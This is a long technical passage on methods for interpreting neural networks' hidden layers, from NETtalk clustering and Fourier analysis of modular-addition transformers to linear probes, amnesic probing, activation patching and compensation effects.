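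Another way to find out what a hidden layer adds is to train a network without one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did this with the 1,000 most common English words. The network got 82% correct with its input connected directly to its output, compared with 98% for a network with 120 hidden units. Most of the task therefore needed no hidden layer, and a statistical summary of a hidden layer could easily be describing how the network handles that part of the task.

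Gorman and Sejnowski made the same comparison in 1988 with networks trained to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder or a rock of roughly the same shape. They used 208 echoes, each described by the energy in 60 frequency bands. In the more careful of two experiments, they clustered the echoes so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. According to the notes to the data set, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, networks without hidden units classified 73.1% of the test echoes correctly, while those with twelve hidden units averaged 90.4%. Trained people scored between 88% and 97%, although they may have heard details that the 60 numbers leave out. The hidden layer clearly mattered more here than in NETtalk, but accuracy figures cannot show what it encoded.

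### Following a sentence

NETtalk handles each group of seven letters separately. Jeffrey Elman wanted to know how a network represents a sentence when it has to remember earlier words. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), he trained a network to predict the next word of sentences from a small artificial version of English, with 8 nouns, 12 verbs, "who" and a full stop. At each step, the network received the new word and a copy of its 70 hidden activations from the previous step, which served as its memory.

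Some of the sentences were difficult, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "boys" even though "Mary chases" comes in between. The network learned to predict the right kind of verb in such places, but only when Elman started training it on simple sentences and gradually added complicated ones.

Elman found the principal components of the hidden activations and plotted the network's path along them as it processed each sentence. He thought clustering, which could show which hidden states were similar, gave too little idea of how the network moved from one to the next. The second component appeared to record whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. When two sentences differed in this but shared the relative clause "who boys chase", their paths stayed apart throughout the clause and came together at the main verb, after which the distinction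 no longer mattered for the network's predictions. Other components separated subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from verbs that cannot have one. In a plot of the first and eleventh components, each relative clause traced roughly the same path as a simple sentence, but in a slightly different place. This pattern broke down after about three levels of clauses within clauses, and the network's predictions worsened most on sentences where the level mattered.

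With 70 components there are 2,415 pairs to plot, and someone who looks through enough of them may find a pattern by luck. The eleventh component is a less obvious choice than the first two. But the difference between singular and plural is hard to attribute to luck, because it lasts exactly as long as the task requires, and Elman's test sentences with relative clauses were new to the network. Elman did not change the second component to see whether the predicted verb changed too. He warned that principal components are linear, but later parts of the network may combine them nonlinearly.

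### Adding the output weights

None of these methods considers what the rest of the network does with a hidden unit. A unit can vary a great deal and have no effect, like the third unit added to the XOR network. In 1989 Dennis Sanger proposed contribution analysis, which replaces each activation with the amount that the unit contributes to an output. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, gives the definition. If hidden unit i has activation h_i, and its connection to output unit j has weight w_ij, the contribution is

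c_ij = s_j · w_ij · h_i

where s_j is +1 if the total arriving at the output unit is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of −4, so that it lowers the total by 3.6. If the total is negative and the right answer is "off", then lowering it helps, and the contribution is +3.6. Sanger calculated contributions for a simplified reading network and then found their principal components. The disadvantage is that every output unit needs its own table, so there are many more numbers to summarise than before.

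Contributions also help answer Christopher Green's question about unit 123, which he thought a network would probably work just as well without. He was right about large networks with units to spare, but wrong about small ones. If one unit's contribution is larger than the total, removing that unit reverses the answer. In one simple model, Bullinaria found that the smallest networks able to do the task depended on such a contribution for every input, while networks with more than 150 hidden units never did.

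Berkeley, Dawson and their colleagues returned to single units in their 1995 study of logical arguments, the study they used against Green. They made density plots of each unit's activation, with one dot for each training example. A dot's horizontal position shows the activation, and its vertical position is shifted randomly so that the dots do not hide each other. In their networks, the dots often fell into separate bands, and they looked for properties that all the examples in a band shared, such as a particular logical connective. The first hidden unit of the XOR network would have bands at 0, 1 and 2, and exactly one input is on in every example in the middle band. The bands in the logic network depended on its value units. Ordinary units tend to spread the dots out, which may leave no bands to interpret.

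### Testing the methods on one network

Bullinaria's chapter is the most useful early check on these methods because it applies most of them to one network, a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units. After training, the network correctly pronounced all 2,998 words in its training set, including the irregular ones, and 98.8% of a list of invented words. About 30 hidden units would have been enough, but Bullinaria wanted to study the effects of brain damage and needed a network that could lose units without failing immediately.

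Clustering gave a sensible tree for the average activations, with vowels, consonants and silent letters in separate groups, but it was misleading for individual words. It put "give" next to "gibe" and "pint" next to "tint", although the network pronounced all four correctly. Anyone with only the tree would conclude that the network had learned the rule about a final "e" but not the exceptions. Averages could mislead too, because the average points for different sounds of the letter "o" were closer to one another than to the words they represented. This is a reason for caution about Rosenberg's tree, which used only averages. Bullinaria also found that all the points were at similar distances from each other (a mean of 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6, for the averages), so the distances gave little basis for grouping them.

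The first three principal components accounted for only 24% of the variance, and a plot of the first two put many exception words in the wrong place. Multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a page to preserve the order of their original distances as closely as possible, did better with the averages. Its distances had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the original ones, compared with 0.56 for two principal components, but it became less reliable with more points.

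Both methods ignore the output weights, so they can miss the variation that determines the output. In the XOR network, the first principal component of the four activation rows accounts for 93% of the variance and roughly corresponds to how many inputs are on. But the output depends almost entirely on the second component, which accounts for the other 7%, so keeping only the first would lose almost all the information about the output.

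Discriminant analysis avoids one of these problems because the researcher chooses in advance which groups to separate. It finds the direction through the activation space that separates them best. Bullinaria used it to separate the long "i" of "pint" from the short "i" of "give", and measured success by the share of the variance along that direction that was due to differences between the groups. With 160 examples, the share was 1.0000, but it was also 1.0000 when he assigned the examples to two groups at random. With 300 units and only 160 examples, some direction nearly always separates any two groups perfectly.

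With all 511 examples, the true groups scored 0.98 and the random ones 0.61. The formula for chance gives 300/510, or 0.59, and applies here too because for two groups this measure equals the R² of a regression that predicts group membership. The true groups scored well above chance, but the direction failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly. Bullinaria generated 14,766 real and invented words to define the direction better and adjusted it until it classified them all, but the borderline cases along it were not the network's own borderline cases. The same adjustment could even separate random groups, though not in a network with 30 hidden units, so the spare units were largely responsible.

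The simplest method worked best. It used the direction the network already has for each sound, which is given by the weights from the hidden units to that sound's output unit. Bullinaria plotted the words along these directions and found the two kinds of "i" clearly separated, with words such as "pint" and "hive" closest to the border. He could then check the earlier results against the network's own directions. The direction from discriminant analysis was 113 degrees from the network's own, and the adjusted one was 63 degrees from it, where 90 degrees would mean the two were unrelated. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angles were 24 and 3 degrees.

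These plots also showed why damaging the network made it mispronounce certain words. When Bullinaria shrank all the network's weights, the words drifted in roughly the same direction, and those nearest the border crossed it first. They were mostly uncommon exception words, which the network then pronounced as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake.

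In a shorter account from 1994, *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria concluded that the traditional methods "cannot be reliably used" on this network. But the alternative needs an output unit for each answer and a hidden layer connected directly to the output, and Bullinaria acknowledged that more complicated output codes would make it much harder to apply. A word's position along one of these directions is, apart from a constant, the total input to the output unit. It shows how close the network came to giving a different answer, but not how the hidden units distinguish the vowel in "pint" from the one in "tint".

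## Can signal analysis explain a trained network completely?

Most early studies found patterns in hidden layers without explaining how the hidden units computed an answer. The best-known attempt at a full explanation concerns a small network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* using the discrete Fourier transform, which engineers use to break signals such as sound into waves. Their analysis is the strongest case for treating a network's insides as data, although the explanation also relied on examining the weights and intervening in the network.

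Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112, then subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, such questions, and Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them for training. Their network was a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind language models. It turns each number into a list of 128 learned values, called an embedding. A step called attention mixes the two embeddings, in proportions that can depend on the numbers, and passes the result to a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. The output weights turn the hidden activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

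The network soon got every training question right, but only by memorising the answers, and it still failed on new questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new questions right too. This delayed success, which researchers call grokking, suggests that the network had learned a general method.

### Breaking a list into waves

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Suppose a hidden unit's activations for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 2, 1 and 4. Their average is 3. A cosine wave that completes one cycle over the four inputs has the values 1, 0, −1, 0. To find how much of this wave the list contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the wave's squared values, which is 2. This gives (5 − 1)/2 = 2. The matching sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) gives (2 − 4)/2 =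 −1. A faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) completes two cycles and gives zero. The activation for input x is therefore

3 + 2·cos(2πx/4) − sin(2πx/4)

Any list of numbers can be rewritten as a sum of waves, so doing this is informative about a network only if a few waves are enough. A list of 113 numbers may need 56 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, plus the average. Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embeddings and found that only six frequencies had large amplitudes. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where each number is how many cycles the wave completes over the 113 inputs. For 433 of the 512 units in the hidden layer, a formula with waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's activations.

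Waves suit this task because adding a fixed number to every input shifts a wave without changing its shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this property as a lemma.

### Adding by rotation

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, and place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Increasing a by 113 makes k full turns and ends at the same point, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The embedding contains the coordinates of this point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network then finds the coordinates for a + b using two identities from school trigonometry:

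cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the right answer.

The method is easy to check with a modulus of 5. Take 3 + 4, which should give 2. At frequency 1 each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores for all five answers are:

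| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Using both frequencies instead of one increases the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5, because the waves line up only at the right answer. Combining frequencies matters more in the larger network. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to nearly zero.

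### From a pattern to an explanation

Periodic activations suggest this method but don't show that the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked at the output weights. Nearly all of the structure in these weights lay in ten directions in activation space, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each of these directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the hidden activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. Bullinaria's most successful method had also used the directions given by the output weights.

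They then intervened on the network and measured its loss, which is close to zero when the network is almost certain of the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Intervention | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 hidden units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
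| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |

The network did worse than guessing when the ten directions were removed. Removing all its other activity slightly improved its performance, so that activity was mostly noise. The same tests gave similar results in four more networks, which started from different random weights and used different sets of three or four frequencies. Removing those key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it.

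The analysis also revealed progress that could not be seen from the outputs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the results on both old and new questions hardly changed. But the later in this period Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies, the more the training results worsened. The general method was developing long before the test results improved, which happened suddenly when the memorised answers faded. Nanda and colleagues could also say something about what most of the hidden units were for, which Christopher Green had thought impossible. For example, 44 of them handled frequency 14.

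### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a network can solve the same kind of problem differently. They called the method of adding angles the clock. It requires multiplication, which attention can provide. They also trained a network with fixed attention, which could only average the two embeddings, and found that it used another method, which they called the pizza.

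An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza works. The numbers 1 and 3 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 12 and 4 add up to 16, which is also 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the same direction. So do 7 and 9, but their midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For this it needs absolute values, which ReLUs can easily produce, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The resulting score is

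|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is that the method cannot determine the total when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which is on every line. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their total is different. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, each with a different frequency, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

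Both types of network arranged the numbers in circles, so a Fourier transform of the embeddings could not distinguish them, but the scores could. For each isolated circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, the clock formula's 75% might have seemed a reasonable fit.

In further experiments, networks with stronger attention tended to use the clock, and those with wider layers tended to use the pizza. But only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. The trigonometric explanations therefore covered a minority of the networks they trained, even on this one task.

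The explanations of the circular networks also had a gap. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that both earlier papers had treated the ReLU layer as a black box. Researchers knew which waves went in and which came out, but not how the units turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that in pizza networks each unit supplies the area of a rectangle under a curve, and the total approximates an integral equal to (2/3)·cos(w(a + b − c)). In their main example, the error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%. They also tried to use the weights to prove a limit on the error without running every input, but the tightest limit they could prove was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency.

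The distinction between the two methods may also be wrong. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They looked at the totals arriving at the hidden units before the ReLU, and found the same disc of midpoints in both. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If this is right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles, the frequencies and the final sum of cosines, but not how the network combines the two numbers. Their interventions gave good evidence about what the hidden layer passed on, but much weaker evidence about how the network computed it.

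### Why this network was easy to explain

Even this partial success depended on favourable conditions. The network had only about 225,000 weights, and the researchers could run it on every possible input. It did only one job, so they could assume that any structure they found served that job. Mathematicians already knew that waves suit addition with a remainder. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies networks trained on related operations, calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder even for other arithmetic with remainders, because not every operation has a known algorithm to look for.

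The activation statistics were only part of the evidence. The output weights showed which directions mattered, and the interventions showed that the network depended on them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods.

### Trigonometry in language models

Circles could help a language model even with ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round, because the last digit of a number repeats every ten and whether it is odd or even repeats every two. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found waves with these periods in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% right.

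The model also had much longer waves, which seemed to give the approximate size of the answer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the long or the short waves. They did so separately for the attention steps and for the MLPs, which are hidden layers like the 512 units in the smaller network. The model's accuracy became:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
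| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its mistakes were smaller than 6. This is what we would expect if long waves give the answer's size and short waves give its last digit.

Finding such waves in one model is a poor reason to assume them in another. A copy of GPT-2-XL that learned addition without first learning from general text had none. It reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the way a model splits up numbers affects whether circles appear. If the model has to produce a long answer in chunks of three digits, each chunk is a sum modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If the whole answer is one chunk, several strategies work, and the result depends on the training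 method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. They used regression to describe how each model represents the numbers from 0 to 99. The best description was a helix, a straight line combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They tested this in GPT-J by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal state for that number with the helix's version of the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real internal state and 6.13 for the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

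The helix did less well than principal components on three other tasks, including division, so it probably does not fully capture how the models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add by the clock method, but could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one for the sum, which is the same step still in dispute for the small network. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics".

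A correct description of a model's representations can suggest the wrong algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months as a circle of twelve, which might wrongly suggest that it moves round that circle to find the answer. Just 28 hidden units in one layer handle the addition, and the same units add ordinary numbers and work out days and hours.

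Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the relevant part of the model's state from the August question into an ordinary sum. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. When they did the same with months questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum, such as 30, into the right month.

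## If information can be read from a hidden layer, does the network use it?

The circle of months in Llama 3.1 8B shows that a pattern can be present in a layer without the network using it for the task it seems suited to. Researchers have found this problem most often with linear probes, the usual tool for finding out what information a hidden layer contains.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a way to monitor deep networks. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it and records the activations h of one layer. A small classifier then learns to predict the labels from them:

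p = softmax(Wh + b)

W contains one row of weights for each possible label, and b one constant for each, so Wh + b gives every label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b but leaves the network unchanged. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The loss would be zero if p were always 1. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at different points inside the network.

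They tried this on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. A probe near the start got 94% of the test images wrong, and the error fell at almost every step through the network, to 31% near the end. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, but it can make the information easier to extract. In the XOR network, a linear probe can predict the right answer from the hidden units but not from the inputs, although the hidden units carry less information. Probes therefore measure how easily a linear model can extract information, not how much there is. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information may therefore be present even if a linear probe fails to find it.

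### Decodable but not used

Adding a third hidden unit to the XOR network, a copy of x1 with no effect on the output, made x1 decodable without changing any answer. The column h3 gives its activations:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe for x1 can be right in all four cases if it can read h3, but in at most three if it can't. For two labels, the softmax reduces to the logistic function σ, and the probe σ(10·h3 − 5) gives a probability that x1 is on of 0.993 when it is on and 0.007 when it is off.

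In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that ordinary training can also leave information in a network that its task doesn't require, without a designer putting it there. Their networks read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For one version of the task, they used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using other sentences in both tenses. In one typical design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data, the figure was 82.9%.

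Most of this information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. Ravichander and colleagues also made up a task in which networks compared the first letters of two strings of a's and b's. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this information, which suggests that irrelevant information survives partly because the network has room for it.

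### What is the probe measuring?

A flexible probe may also learn the task by itself, with little help from the network. Bullinaria had already found that discriminant analysis could separate two random groups of words perfectly when there were enough hidden units. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this kind of comparison into a standard check. They probed a language model called ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones:

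| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's extra 0.1 points are poor evidence about ELMo, since that probe could memorise nearly anything. The choice of measure can also change which layer ranks higher. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

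Control tasks soon drew criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they are unlike language because they give "love" only one tag, though in English it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and ranked worst in the study by selectivity, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalizes complicated probes.

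Researchers still use selectivity, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the answer to overly powerful probes. They now tend to design controls to test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes of a model's step-by-step reasoning had merely learned each step's position. Its control shuffled the labels among steps at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

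A probe can separate two classes perfectly and still respond to something other than the property it is meant to measure. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example with two scores. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. One score is T and the other is T + 0.5·N. The second score is 1 or 1.5 for reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 for the rest, so both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't. But only the second changes when someone adds or removes praise for the food.

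Klein tested real probes with edits of this kind. In the training data, opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among probes of the model Qwen2.5-7B that were about equally accurate, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. The effect mostly disappeared when the training data did not link the two opinions. Some probes meant to detect lies have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that several fell below chance once the test separated truth from things that usually go with it.

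### Removing what the probe finds

None of these checks shows whether the network uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property and seeing whether the network did worse. If a probe's weights point in the direction w, the following formula removes everything along that direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

A new probe may still find the property in what remains, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

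In the XOR network, removing information about whether both inputs are on can also remove the count of how many are on. A probe could first use h2, and removing that direction sets h2 to zero. But h1 is 2 when both inputs are on and lower otherwise, so the next probe uses h1, which must also be removed. The output is then always 0, which is wrong only when exactly one input is on.

Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. They studied the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to produce, and BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

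| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly mattered. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and random removal did nearly as much damage. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. When BERT had to predict masked words instead, removing them lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal did. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues found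 almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but they could hardly have found a reliable one with only six properties. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply use, because one clear case is enough to show this.

Newer methods such as LEACE replace the repeated probing with a single calculation, but they too assume the property is encoded linearly, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) notes. Careful probing papers have also narrowed their claims. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for example, uses probe accuracy only to measure how well a property can be decoded and makes no causal claims. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes other researchers who skip probes and look directly for representations that change the output when altered.

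### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers intervene on activations in three main ways. One is ablation, which removes part of the activations by setting it to zero or replacing it with its value from an unrelated input. If the output gets worse, the network was using that part, but this alone does not show what information the part carried.

Activation patching is a more specific test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably carries information about the landmark or its city. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching can test what information a component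 carries as well as whether the component matters.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction often comes from a probe (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026). If the output changes as expected, the direction can control the behaviour. But the activations might never move that far along v in normal use, so steering is weaker evidence about what the network ordinarily does.

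Probes and interventions often give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. Intervening had the largest effect at layer 5, which the probe could not have identified because its accuracy was the same at every layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear methods could recover a concept's category in all four models tested. The directions these methods used also considerably influenced the next word in two Llama models, but often had little influence in Qwen3 14B.

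### Networks that compensate

An ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that total. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 1,209 factual prompts to measure how much each layer of a seven-billion-parameter model added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then ablated the layers one at a time and recorded how far the final score fell.

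In most layers, the fall was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost some of their input. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers normally push down the score of the leading answer, and they did so less when the score was already lower. In the middle of the network, these two reactions restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that directly contributes 10 points lowers the final score by only about 3.

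*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to". Three attention heads (parts of an attention layer) copy the name "Mary" to the output. After the researchers ablated them, two other heads that normally suppress the copied name accounted for 39% of the recovery. These two heads seem to contribute more by easing their suppression when there is no copied name to suppress than by taking over the copying.

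*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, even without any intervention, each layer in five of seven model families tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had just added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A probe may therefore detect information that the next layer is about to remove, and a researcher may have to steer very strongly to have any lasting effect.

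### Patches that work by an unused route

Patching can mislead in the opposite direction, by making something look important when it is not. Makelov and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The output is always x, and the information travels through h3. The first unit varies but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect it but is always zero.

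The hidden layer is (5, 0, 5) when the input is 5 and (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1. Patching h3 from the first run into the second changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching h1 or h2 alone changes nothing. But a researcher might patch the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The two runs differ along this direction because h1 differs, and the patch splits that difference between both units, adding 2 to each. The layer becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This patch has the same effect on the output as patching h3, although the network never computes its output through h1 and h2.

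Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. They used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP layer meant to encode which name came first. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that the layer's output weights can pass on, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream had a much larger effect, reducing the preference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% after the same restriction. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

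Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the optimisation method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a good direction can also fail the test. In the three-unit network, they calculated that the test would leave h3 with only 20% of its effect. This figure assumes that the shortened direction is not rescaled to its full length. With rescaling, h3 passes, but so does the misleading direction, so the test cannot separate the two in this network either way.

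Wu and colleagues also noted that the patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's choice only 4.2% of the time, which they considered a failure to find anything. Their complaint about the size of the effect is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why patching one direction should have a larger effect than patching the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, though they think this is unlikely to happen in so many layers.

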